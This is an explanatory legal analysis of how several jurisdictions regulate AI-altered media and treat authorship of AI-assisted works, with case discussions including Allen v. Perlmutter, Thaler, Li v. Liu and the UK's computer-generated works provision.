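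India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amendments cover audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it "appears to be real, authentic or true" and passes for a real person or event. In October 2025 the government had proposed that a label fill at least a tenth of the picture, but the final rules instead require a prominent label. They separate AI-generated from AI-assisted work mainly by excluding "routine or good-faith editing" that does not materially change the meaning.

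A wedding photographer who uses AI to open a guest's closed eyes is a difficult case for the good-faith exclusion. Such retouching is routine and she means no harm, but the guest's eyes were shut when she took the picture. The law probably exempts her. But good faith is an awkward test for a platform, which receives a file and knows nothing about the editor's motives.

### One photograph in three versions

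Suppose a newspaper has a photograph of a mayor speaking in a half-empty square. It makes three versions with an AI editing tool that has more than a million users. In the first, the tool corrects the brightness. In the second, it removes a protester's placard. In the third, it replaces the background with an AI-generated image of a packed crowd.

| Law | Brightness corrected | Placard removed | Crowd generated |
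|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hidden mark | No | Yes, because the meaning changes | Yes |
| EU, visible label | No | Probably | Yes |
| China, visible label | No | Only if the alteration is "significant" | Yes |
| California, hidden disclosure | Probably not | Unclear, because the tool altered a picture it may not have created | Probably |
| South Korea | Probably not | Unclear, because the act speaks of generated output | Yes, from the tool's supplier |
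| India | No, because colour adjustment is excluded | Probably | Yes |

The laws nearly agree about the first and third versions, and most of the uncertainty is about the second. If the tool had removed a litter bin instead of the placard, the European and Indian answers would probably change to no, since the picture's meaning would stay the same. California's answer would be unclear for either object. A test based on meaning can distinguish the bin from the placard, but it has to be applied by someone who understands the picture. Software can apply a test based only on what it did to the image, but that test treats the two removals alike.

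### Colorado presumes that AI made the video

All these laws depend on someone being able to find out whether AI was involved, but in an election dispute, the person who knows is usually the person under suspicion. Colorado's election officials deal with this through a rebuttable presumption, set out in the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2024). As of January 2025, the rule applied to deepfakes of candidates or current officeholders that reached Colorado voters.

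If officials initially find that a campaign-finance complaint alleges a potential violation, and the person accused fails to give "substantial evidence" of how the communication was made, officials may presume that the accused "created, edited, or modified" it with generative AI. The presumption is enough to bring the case before a hearing officer. It lapses once the accused has appeared and answered the complaint at a hearing.

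The presumption prevents people from blocking a case by staying silent, but it cannot decide the case against someone who responds. Suppose a campaign posts an unlabelled clip in which the opposing candidate seems to slur her words. An editor made it by slowing down real footage in ordinary video software. If he hands over his project file, the presumption never arises. If he ignores the officials' letter, they may wrongly presume that he used AI, but he can end the presumption by answering the complaint.

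The presumption settles only whether generative AI was involved, so the vague part of the inquiry remains. If the mayor were running for re-election and her campaign published the picture with the generated crowd, officials could presume from the campaign's silence that AI made the crowd. They would still have to decide whether a false audience makes the picture a deepfake of the mayor, who did give the speech.

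### Connecticut's question about layoffs

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law in May 2026, requires some employers to disclose information about the reasons for layoffs. Any employer that must give notice of a plant closing or mass layoff has to disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI or another technological change, according to the official bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The duty began on 1 October 2026, and the employer makes the disclosure to the state's Department of Labor, according to *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. That wording does not require the employer to tell the workers.

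"Related to" is a very vague causal phrase. The National Law Review takes it to cover AI or other technology that was a "contributing factor". Suppose an insurer closes a claims office with 120 staff because it has lost customers, and software has also taken over the typing that 20 of them did. Under the contributing-factor reading, the layoffs are "related to" the software. A stricter reading would exclude them if the office would have closed even without the software. A company that cuts staff to pay for new data centres is a harder case, because its spending on AI caused the layoffs but its use of AI may not have.

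The words "or another technological change" are useful because the insurer does not have to work out whether its form-reading software is AI. This avoids the disputes about definitions that trouble lenders in Europe. However, a yes may refer to a chatbot or a new conveyor belt. The answer also does not include a number, so the state would learn that technology played some part in 120 job losses, but not that it accounted for 20 of them.

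### Free-speech limits on labels

Connecticut's employers report facts about their own business to an agency. A law that makes people add words to their own videos is harder to defend in the United States, because the First Amendment protects people from compelled speech as well as censorship.

The leading case on AI labels is *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parody only with a label saying the content had been manipulated. The label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and Kohls showed that it would fill the screen on his. In October 2024 a federal judge suspended most of the law, finding that the label would ruin the joke and force the parodist to deliver the state's message. He initially left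 in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content, but in August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

States that want labels can reply that the court objected to an oversized label on political satire, and that courts have accepted more modest ones. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers' advertisements to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, as long as the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclaimers that say who paid for an election advertisement. A short label such as "AI generated the crowd in this picture" is factual and takes up little space, but "manipulated" or "deceptive" is a judgment of the speaker, who may dispute it.

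*Zauderer* supports disclosure laws more strongly for commercial advertising than for other speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend it to a notice about state services, including abortion, that pregnancy clinics had to display, partly because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services. The Court also rejected a second notice as unduly burdensome, since an unlicensed clinic might have had to print it in as many as 13 languages in every advertisement. A state that wanted to require labels on political videos would do best to cover only realistic depictions of things that did not happen, exempt obvious satire and ordinary editing, and ask for a few neutral words. Even then, a judge might treat the label as a burden on political speech and ask whether fact-checking or a rival's reply would have been enough.

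## Human authorship in American copyright rulings

The newspaper that put an AI-generated crowd behind the mayor would also want to stop rivals from copying the picture. In the United States, it could probably claim copyright in its photograph of the mayor but not in the crowd, because a person took the photograph and software made the crowd. Cases are harder when a person and a machine worked on the same part of a picture. American courts first faced a version of this problem with photography.

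### The photographer's choices

In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde, and the printing company Burrow-Giles printed 85,000 copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). It described an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and relied on what Sarony had done before he took the picture. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

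The Court left open whether a photograph that is a "mere mechanical reproduction" has an author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court brief in a dispute over an AI image, stresses this limit. It cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), in which an appeals court held that a photographer had no rights in the piggyback pose of a father and daughter he had photographed, in their clothes, or in the church behind them. So copyright in an ordinary photograph already covers only some features of the picture.

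### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author and claimed no creative contribution of his own. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued. The U.S. District Court in Washington upheld the refusal, noting that the two sides had narrowed the case to the legal question of whether copyright covers a work that an AI system generated autonomously.

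In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit also ruled for the Office, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It held that the Copyright Act protects only works "authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges relied on provisions that make sense only for people. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow, widower or children can exercise some of the rights after the author dies. The words "in the first instance" leave room for companies, which the act treats as authors of their employees' work, because a human employee still has to create that work.

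The court expressly did not decide how much a person using AI as a tool must contribute for the work to be copyrighted, as the law-firm blog IP & Media Law Updates points out in *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). That question could not arise in Thaler's case because he had claimed no contribution.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. That leaves the ruling against him in force, but it does not mean that the justices agree with it, and it sets no national precedent. The ruling binds federal trial judges in Washington, D.C. Judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it, including those in Colorado and California, where the two suits about mixed works are pending.

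Judges elsewhere would probably reach the same result on Thaler's facts. Appeals courts have refused copyright in a wildflower garden and rejected a copyright claim made for a monkey that took photographs of itself. The most useful precedent for AI is *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), about a book that its publishers attributed to celestial beings. The court required "some element of human creativity" and found it in how people had selected and arranged the revelations, so the publishers could own the copyright in the compilation even though they hadn't written the text.

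### How the Office splits a work

Copyright begins when someone creates a work, and nobody has to register it. But American authors normally have to register before they can sue, and a prompt registration creates a presumption in court that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. The Copyright Office published guidance on AI in March 2023, and an application for a mixed work now goes roughly like this:

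1. The applicant tells the Office if the work contains more than a de minimis amount of AI-generated material. A brief statement is enough, without a list of tools or percentages.
2. If the examiner has doubts, she asks how the person used the software, and may ask for the prompts and earlier versions.
3. The applicant disclaims the AI material by filling in a part of the form that limits the claim.
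4. The Office registers what the person created, such as the text, the edits or the arrangement.
5. If the applicant refuses to disclaim the AI material, the Office refuses the whole application.

The Copyright Office handles works that mix human and AI material by severance, an approach it applied to other mixed works long before AI. Someone registering a reissue of a public-domain novel with a new introduction and illustrations has to disclaim the novel. As early as 1909, applicants were asked on the form to identify the "new matter" in a book.

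In copyright, "de minimis" refers to how much machine-made material remains in the finished work, whereas in Colorado's lending law it refers to how much software affected a decision. If a chatbot suggests a crucial plot twist and the novelist writes the scene herself, she has nothing to disclose despite the machine's large influence, because the twist is only an idea. The copyright version is easier to check because an examiner can look at the work. The Copyright Office admits that some future cases may be a "closer call".

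### Four works near the line

The Copyright Office's best-known decisions concern pictures, and they differ in how much the person did after the software produced its first image.

| Work | What the person did | What the Office protected |
|---|---|---|
| *Suryast* | Took a photograph and had an app restyle it after Van Gogh | Nothing in the new picture |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | Wrote a comic book, prompted Midjourney for the pictures and laid out the pages | The text, and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with it |
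| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Prompted Midjourney at least 624 times, chose one image and retouched it | Nothing, after the artist refused an offer to register his own changes |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Generated a picture and had software remake chosen regions of it | The selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated parts |

Ankit Sahni made *Suryast* by giving an app called RAGHAV his photograph of a sunset, along with Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to copy. In December 2023, the Copyright Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register the image because, according to Knowing Machines' *Registration of “SURYAST”*, Sahni had not supplied the "expressive elements of pictorial authorship" in the result. Sahni still owns his photograph, but copyright in a new version of an older work covers only what its maker added, and the Office credited the swirling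 brushwork to the app.

The Copyright Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn* before discovering that the artist, Kris Kashtanova, had made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. It opened cancellation proceedings and replaced the certificate with a narrower one. Kashtanova had used hundreds of prompts to keep the main character consistent across 24 images, according to *Copyright Office denies Jason Allen was author of Theatre D’Opera image* (2023), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The Office did not think this made Kashtanova the author of the pictures, though it accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures could be human authorship. A rival may therefore use Zarya's portraits in a different story but may not copy the comic's pages.

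Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt he entered. Allen eventually chose one, had the software produce four variations of it, and kept one of those, so he picked his image from at least 2,500. He then enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again. The Copyright Office examiner agreed that he had "added new creative authorship" and offered to register that part. Allen insisted on registering the whole picture, so the Office refused his application.

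Kent Keirsey, who ran the image-software company Invoke at the time, made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by generating a picture, then repeatedly marking a region and having the software fill it with something new. All the visible material came from AI. The Copyright Office registered the picture in January 2025 as a composite work, based on what *Artificial intelligence and copyright* on Kris Yotam's wiki calls human-driven selection, arrangement and coordination.

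Allen and Keirsey both chose among images that software had made, but they were treated differently because Allen accepted one complete image, while Keirsey combined parts that he had chosen separately. Allen's lawyers conceded that picking a shell on a beach may not make anyone the owner of that shell. On this reasoning, someone who arranges 200 shells into a portrait can own the arrangement. Two shells are presumably too few, though, and nobody can say how many are enough.

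An artist who knows about these decisions could also change her working method to suit them. Suppose she likes the first picture the software gives her. If she accepts it as it is, she has no copyright in it. If she has the software remake the sky, a tree and a dog, she has a fair claim to copyright in the arrangement, even if the new picture looks much like the old one. She really did make three extra choices rather than just relabel her work, but they may not have improved the picture.

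### Why prompts alone do not count

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office argued that prompts mostly convey ideas, which copyright does not protect. Its 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compares the user to a client who commissions a painting, who may describe it in detail and reject several attempts without becoming its author.

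The Office's main evidence is that one prompt can produce very different pictures. In the *Zarya* file, the prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four rabbits with different poses, lighting and floors. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and the government's lawyers thought at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney's documentation showed twelve different owl-shaped jugs for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". Midjourney also warned users there that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and that the software would randomise anything they left out.

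In the Copyright Office's view, repeated attempts do not strengthen an AI user's claim to copyright, because the amount of work is irrelevant. The Supreme Court held in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) that hard work does not earn a copyright without some originality. The Office also treats a long series of attempts as a sign that the user lacked control, since someone who could determine the result would not need hundreds of tries. But a long series is evidence of poor control only if the user already knew what she wanted. Novelists control every word, yet they rewrite a sentence many times because they have not yet decided what they want.

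The Copyright Office recognises human authorship in some work made with AI. If a person puts her own drawing into an AI tool and it remains perceptible in the output, her copyright covers that part of the result. The Office also recognises that tools for remaking one region of an image at a time, like Keirsey's, can let a user control where individual elements go.

### Allen and the camera

Allen sued in September 2024, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour. According to IP & Media Law Updates, his main argument is that the Office lets photographers own pictures even when chance decides much of what is in them, but expects Midjourney users to control the details precisely. Allen also argues that an author need not make the picture with his own hands, since Sarony had assistants who staged the scene and worked the camera.

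Allen cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings copied from old paintings, to support the idea that an artist can adopt an accident as his own work. The judges remarked that if a thunderclap made an engraver's hand slip, he could adopt the slip and copyright the result. Allen also argues that his picture meets the law's low standard of originality, noting in his motion that it "literally won a state art competition", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025).

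In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office replied that the dispute is about whose originality the picture shows, since nobody had called it unoriginal. An engraver who slips still makes the mark himself, whereas Midjourney generated Allen's entire image from random visual noise and a trained model. Allen's description of his prompts mentioned the subject, tone, use of colour and historical style, but he did not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses, the background or the position of the lights.

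The Office also draws on older cases about people who work through others. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), an appeals court held that a man who directed a printer in specific detail could be the author of a map, because the printer only transcribed what the man had worked out. So a person can be an author without physically making the work, if whoever carries out the instructions adds nothing substantial.

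Allen is right that chance alone should not defeat a claim, and the Office agrees. His camera analogy is less convincing on the question of control. Choosing one image from 2,500 amounts to about eleven yes-or-no decisions, which can distinguish 2,048 possibilities. A photographer who keeps one frame out of 2,500 makes the same kind of choice, but she has also decided where to stand, which lens to use and when to press the button, and those decisions affect every frame. Allen's equivalent would be his prompts, but he refused to disclose them, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

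That refusal may hurt Allen badly. A judge reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the evidence the agency had, so the court cannot read the 624 prompts and look for their effects in the picture. The government's evidence has gaps too, because it had to infer what Allen could control from Midjourney's general instructions and other people's images of rabbits and owls. It also claims that no prompt, however detailed, could have been enough, because a description always leaves something out. That doesn't prove the point, since a photographer doesn't choose most of the details in her picture either, and she still owns the copyright.

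The government can win without settling how much control makes a prompter an author. Allen claimed the entire picture, so the Office needs to show only that more than a de minimis part of it came from Midjourney. Even if his prompts made him the author of half of it, his refusal to disclaim the other half would justify the Office's decision. The judge might also defer to the Office on how closely Midjourney follows prompts, which looks like a question of fact. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact but decide for themselves what a statute means, and whether a prompter can be an author looks like a question of law.

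Law360's page tracking *Allen v. Perlmutter* lists William J. Martinez as the judge and the government's January filing as the latest development. Martinez does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. If Allen wins, the court would usually order the Copyright Office to reconsider his application, and the Office could then refuse it again for better reasons.

### When the software does as it is told

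The government says in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern newer image models, released from early 2025, that let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. It says there is no sign that, in Allen's version of Midjourney, his first 623 prompts affected how the software handled the 624th. He could only accept a whole image or try again. Newer software can keep the picture and change only what the user mentions, so each instruction can build on the earlier ones.

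The twelve owls are evidence of two separate problems, that the user could not predict the image and that she did not choose its details. Many image generators let the user fix the random noise from which the software starts, so that the same prompt produces the same owl every time. She could then predict the owl exactly on the second attempt, but she still would not have chosen the shape of its eyes. Predictability is therefore a poor test of authorship, and the Copyright Office would do better to rely on who decided the details.

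A designer might ask a newer image tool for a picture of a woman in a garden, then tell it to turn the woman's head, change the dress to green velvet, move the lamp to the left, dim it and soften the smile. The software makes only those changes. The Supreme Court credited Sarony for the same kinds of choices about pose, costume, light and expression in his photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Copyright Office could reply that "green velvet" is an idea and that the software drew the folds, but Sarony didn't design the folds of Wilde's coat either. He arranged the scene around them.

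A consistent answer would treat the designer like a photographer. She would own the combination of pose, lighting and placement that she directed, and anyone could copy the folds. This approach keeps the control standard but drops the Copyright Office's shorthand that prompts alone are insufficient, because that shorthand generalises about the tools of a particular period. The Office itself said in 2025 that prompts might one day give users enough control.

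The standard is harder to apply when a single image mixes human and machine choices. An examiner can easily separate the words of a comic from its pictures. But she cannot tell from a finished image that the designer chose the angle of the head while the software chose the fingers, so she would need the whole editing history. Even that history would not show a specific instruction that turned the designer into an author.

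### Sahni's lawsuit over *Suryast*

PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports that Sahni sued the Office through his company in Los Angeles on 8 May 2026. Like Allen, he relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a judge to set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious. He argues that the Office promises to consider each application individually but applied a blanket rule against AI and ignored the facts of his case.

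IP & Media Law Updates suggests that Sahni's facts may be stronger than Allen's. Allen started from text, whereas Sahni started from a photograph that is undisputedly his and remains visible in the result. It is also unclear what the Office would want Sahni to disclaim. The Office could ask him to exclude the brushwork, but the brushwork covers the whole picture, including the parts where the photograph shows through.

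The commentary also counts Sahni's choice of Van Gogh as a creative selection perceptible in the result. This argument is less persuasive, because thousands of people could choose the same famous painting, and a style is an idea, which copyright does not protect. Sahni has a better argument about his photograph. If the Office stands by its 2025 statement about a person's own work remaining visible in the output, it should at least explain why his photograph did not count. The reason may be that he already owns the photograph, and that a certificate for the new picture should cover only new material.

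Sahni may have less at stake in his lawsuit than it seems. Anyone who copies *Suryast* also copies whatever remains of the sunset photograph, so he could probably sue over the copying of the photograph. But he has no right in the Van Gogh effect, which another photographer could get from the same app in a few seconds. There appears to be no ruling in this case either, and a victory might only require the Office to consider his application more carefully.

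### Where severance moves the difficulty

With severance, the Copyright Office doesn't have to decide whether a comic book is 40% or 60% human. Severance also suits the purpose of copyright fairly well, since writers are still rewarded for what they wrote and nobody gets a monopoly on machine output.

Severance works less well on Allen's image than on a comic book. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office refused registration because the work contained inseparable AI-generated material. The Office's lawyers now say that Allen could probably have registered his contributions with a short disclaimer. Both statements can be true, because a form can validly claim the artist's changes and exclude the AI-generated image even if nobody could mark the border between them on the picture.

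A judge has to find that border when the owner sues. Suppose Allen had accepted the offer and a shop then sold posters of the finished picture. The shop would have copied both his Photoshop work and Midjourney's image, but he could recover only for his own part. The judge would have to work out which changes he made and whether they were creative or merely removed blemishes. Comparing saved files from before and after his edits would show the changes, but without the earlier file nobody could tell a figure he had retouched from one that Midjourney had drawn that way. If the shop had obtained the original Midjourney image, it could print that without his permission.

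Severance also depends on applicants telling the truth. Allen's application, filed six months before the Office published its AI guidance, named him as sole author and didn't mention AI. The Office learned that he had used it because the prize had made the picture famous. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it, so it is unlikely to notice AI in the work of someone obscure. An applicant who doesn't disclose AI may get a certificate for the whole work instead of part of it, and a judge will then presume that the certificate is accurate until the other side proves otherwise.

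A court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal judge in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. But courts do this only after a lawsuit has begun and the other side has found the evidence. The vague line between human and AI work makes it harder to prove that an applicant knew her information was false, because she can say she believed the AI material was de minimis or that her editing had made it hers.

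A rival with money at stake may be able to check claims of human authorship that the Copyright Office cannot. One pending case concerns Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden stick with a face and a baseball bat from the AI-made "Italian brainrot" memes. When Mementum, a French company that claims to own the character, sought a licence fee from the makers of a game that uses it, they sued. In their July 2026 complaint, quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over Italian brainrot could shape who owns ai art* (2026), they argue that Mementum's rights "do not exist" because copyright requires a human author. Mementum disputes this, according to GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur*. In an American lawsuit, unlike in an application, each side can demand the other's files and question people under oath. The game's makers can therefore ask for Mementum's prompts and editing files,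 whereas Allen was able to keep his prompts from the Office.

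## Copyright outside the United States, and patent inventorship

Chinese judges decide whether a person is the author of an AI image by weighing what she typed, which settings she chose and what she changed afterwards. Mementum would therefore not have much hope of winning in a Chinese court unless it produced its prompts and editing files. The rulings since 2023 give some idea of how consistently this factor test works.

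### A portrait on the fourth attempt

In February 2023 a social-media user named Li made a realistic portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it online. Days later a blogger named Liu used it to illustrate a poem, and Li sued. The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) describes how Li made the picture:

1. Li picked two ready-made model files and typed 25 descriptive terms, including black eyes, reddish-brown plaits, "golden hour" and film grain.
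2. Li added a much longer list of things to avoid, such as bad hands and extra fingers. Li had written only the first eight terms, which ruled out paintings, cartoons and the like, and had copied the rest from an online forum.
3. Li chose the number of processing steps (33), the height (768), how closely the software should follow the prompt (9) and the "seed", the number that sets the starting noise. This produced the first picture.
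4. Li reduced the influence of one model file, then changed the seed by one, then added nine terms such as "shy" and "cool pose". Each change produced a new picture, and Li published the last.

The judges held that Li was the author. They accepted that the software had drawn almost all the lines and colours, but credited Li with designing the woman through the prompts, arranging the layout through the settings, and making aesthetic choices in the corrections. In their view, a user's claim is stronger the more the instructions differ from other people's and the more precisely they describe the composition. Li had sought 5,000 yuan. The judges ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), according to CIPToday's *BIC rules on copyright dispute over AI-generated image* (2023).

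The court also considered the comparison the U.S. Copyright Office draws between someone who writes prompts and a client who commissions a painting. It rejected the comparison because a painter has a will and judgment of her own, while the software has neither. That explains why the software cannot be the author, but it doesn't establish that Li is. The picture may have no author at all, as the U.S. office would say.

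Li's evidence of control was uneven. Li specified the hair, the light and the gaze towards the camera, which are the kind of choices Sarony made when he photographed Oscar Wilde. But "masterpiece" and "best quality" don't describe any particular picture, and changing the seed by one alters the picture unpredictably. The judges were impressed that changing the prompts and settings at the trial produced different pictures. Changing the seed alone also does that, so the difference is weak evidence of Li's control.

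### Half a heart, three chairs and a pendant

A second Chinese court granted copyright protection to an image of half a heart that its maker had generated with Midjourney and refined in Photoshop, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025).

In March 2025 the Zhangjiagang People's Court refused copyright protection for three pictures of children's chairs. The designer had made them with a short Midjourney prompt for a chair shaped like a cute pink butterfly, with jelly and glass textures and a light background. She posted the pictures and the prompt to interest manufacturers. After licensing talks failed, the other party used her prompt to develop its own chairs. She could not recreate her images from almost identical prompts, which the judges took as a sign that the software had determined the details.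 They also found no evidence that she had chosen among or modified the results.

Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) argues that the three courts applied one principle to different facts, because Li and the maker of the half heart improved their pictures over several rounds and the chair designer stopped after the first. This is a fair reading, and it supports the test. But Li made three rounds of changes and the chair designer made none, so the cases give little guidance about someone who adds "wooden legs" to her prompt and keeps the second picture.

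The ability to recreate the image also depends partly on the software, since Stable Diffusion let Li fix the model files and the seed. Someone who worked just as hard with a less repeatable tool might be unable to recreate their image.

China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* describes a later Beijing Internet Court case about a picture of a cat pendant. A content creator named Zhou sued a former business partner for using the picture. Zhou had kept no records from the software and instead offered a simulation made during the lawsuit. The court rejected the simulation and ruled against Zhou, who also lost on appeal.

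Li's evidence was also a recreation, but Li re-entered the original prompts, settings and seed and got the same picture, while Zhou had the software describe the finished picture in words, which anyone with a copy of the picture could have done. One of the judges, Wang Yanjie, advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed.

Records make the line easier to prove, but they do less against people who adapt their behaviour to the test. As in America, someone who likes her first picture can run a few trivial rounds and keep the log. In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, 张 (2025) says he thinks the courts' comparison with photography fails because a camera mechanically fixes what the photographer has in mind, while generative AI transforms it. Under his proposal, the author must also have pictured the result and kept enough control for her idea to be an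 effective cause of it. This would filter out trivial rounds, but it would introduce another vague phrase, "effective cause".

### Prompts as works in their own right

In November 2025 a Shanghai court ruled on whether copyright can protect a prompt itself (McCarthy Tétrault, *Copyright in AI Prompts*, 2026). An art company had written six Midjourney prompts that combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. Others used the same prompts and published the very similar pictures they got. The court dismissed the company's claim because the prompts merely listed conventional elements and so conveyed ideas, which copyright does not protect (정, *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, 2026). A prompt with a narrative structure or a distinctive arrangement of language might qualify for protection.

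Li's prompt was also a list of conventional elements. The rulings don't formally conflict, since Li claimed copyright in the picture and the art company claimed it in the words. But if such a list contains only ideas, it is hard to see how typing one makes someone the author of the resulting picture. The best answer is that Li's authorship came from the prompts together with the corrections, but then it depends heavily on three small changes.

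On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions to guide judges in applying existing law to AI disputes. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, reports that the court left open whether AI output can qualify for copyright because opinions had differed too much during the drafting. Lower courts still decide the question case by case. Later that month, a Wuhan court's ruling for the makers of a 47-episode AI-assisted drama became public, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026). A rival had copied the whole series a day after its release, changed the title and inserted advertisements.

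### The British question of who

The United Kingdom has a rule that mostly avoids measuring the human share. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It gives the copyright to whoever undertook the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". (Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* describes the provision as unique, but Ireland, New Zealand and India have similar ones.)

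If an artist makes a poster with AI from one line of text, nobody owns the copyright in the United States, but somebody does in Britain, at least as the statute is written. A British court therefore doesn't need to decide whether one line was enough human work. The amount of human work still affects how long the right lasts, which is 50 years for a computer-generated work and the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary one. An owner whose work is wrongly classed as computer-generated therefore loses some decades of protection, but not all of it.

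It can also be unclear who made the arrangements for a work. The artist typed the prompt, a software company trained the model, and perhaps an employer paid for the subscription. In *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, RPC expects the author usually to be the person who enters the prompts. The main precedent, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned the images shown on screen while someone played a computer pool game. The judge decided that the programmer had made the arrangements, because the player had contributed no artistic skill or labour. Someone who writes 50 prompts contributes far more than a pool player, though someone who types "nice poster" perhaps does not. If courts follow *Nova*, they will have to consider how much each person contributed when deciding who the author is.

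A deeper doubt is whether section 9(3) protects anything. British courts require a work to be original, and since adopting the European test they have asked whether it is the "author's own intellectual creation". A picture without a human author can hardly pass that test. Either Parliament meant to exempt such works from the requirement, or section 9(3) names an owner for works that have no copyright.

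The UK government consulted on the provision from December 2024 to February 2025, and later that year Parliament required it to report on AI and copyright. It published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* reports that the government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection. According to IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, the government would prefer to remove the provision but will keep it under review for now, and AI-assisted works could remain protected.

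Repealing section 9(3) would simplify the statute but make the vague line between AI-assisted and wholly generated work more important. At present, a British artist with a doubtful claim to authorship can fall back on that section. Without it, she would have no copyright in her picture if a judge decided that it was wholly generated.

### Free choices in Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Union has no such fallback. Its top court explained the "own intellectual creation" test in *Painer* (2011), a case about a school portrait. A photographer can show her personal touch through "free and creative choices", such as the pose, lighting, framing and developing technique. The American judges credited Sarony with similar choices.

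European judges have had few occasions to apply the test to AI. In 2023 a Prague court rejected a claim to a picture made with the image generator DALL-E. The claimant said he had asked for two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, with only their hands visible. He had no evidence beyond his own word that he had created the picture, and Zhou lost in Beijing for the same reason. The court added that a person had not made the picture and that the prompt was only an idea, a position much less favorable to claimants than *Li v. Liu*.

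Italy's highest civil court was more open to software in the same year. The broadcaster RAI had used a digital picture of a flower as scenery for the Sanremo song festival, and argued that software had generated the picture. The judges held that RAI had raised this argument too late, but remarked that using software does not rule out creativity and only calls for a closer look at how much of the creativity came from the software. This puts the burden roughly where the Chinese courts put it, but does not tell artists which records to keep.

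Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gave more help in its 2024 guidance, which lists factors such as the amount and content of a user's instructions, the number of attempts and the selection among results. Detailed instructions about the expression count in the user's favour. A large number of attempts does not count by itself, but revising the instructions in response to each result may show creative contribution. This is a sensible way to treat Allen's 624 prompts, because it separates revision from repetition.

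South Korea's registration office uses severance. In December 2023 it registered *AI Suro's Wife*, a film whose makers had used AI for most of the material, as a compilation. The individual pictures are unprotected, as in *Zarya of the Dawn*.

### From a significant contribution back to conception

American patent law requires an applicant to name the people who invented what she claims. The traditional test of inventorship is conception, which means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Like copyright, patent law excludes machines. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor.

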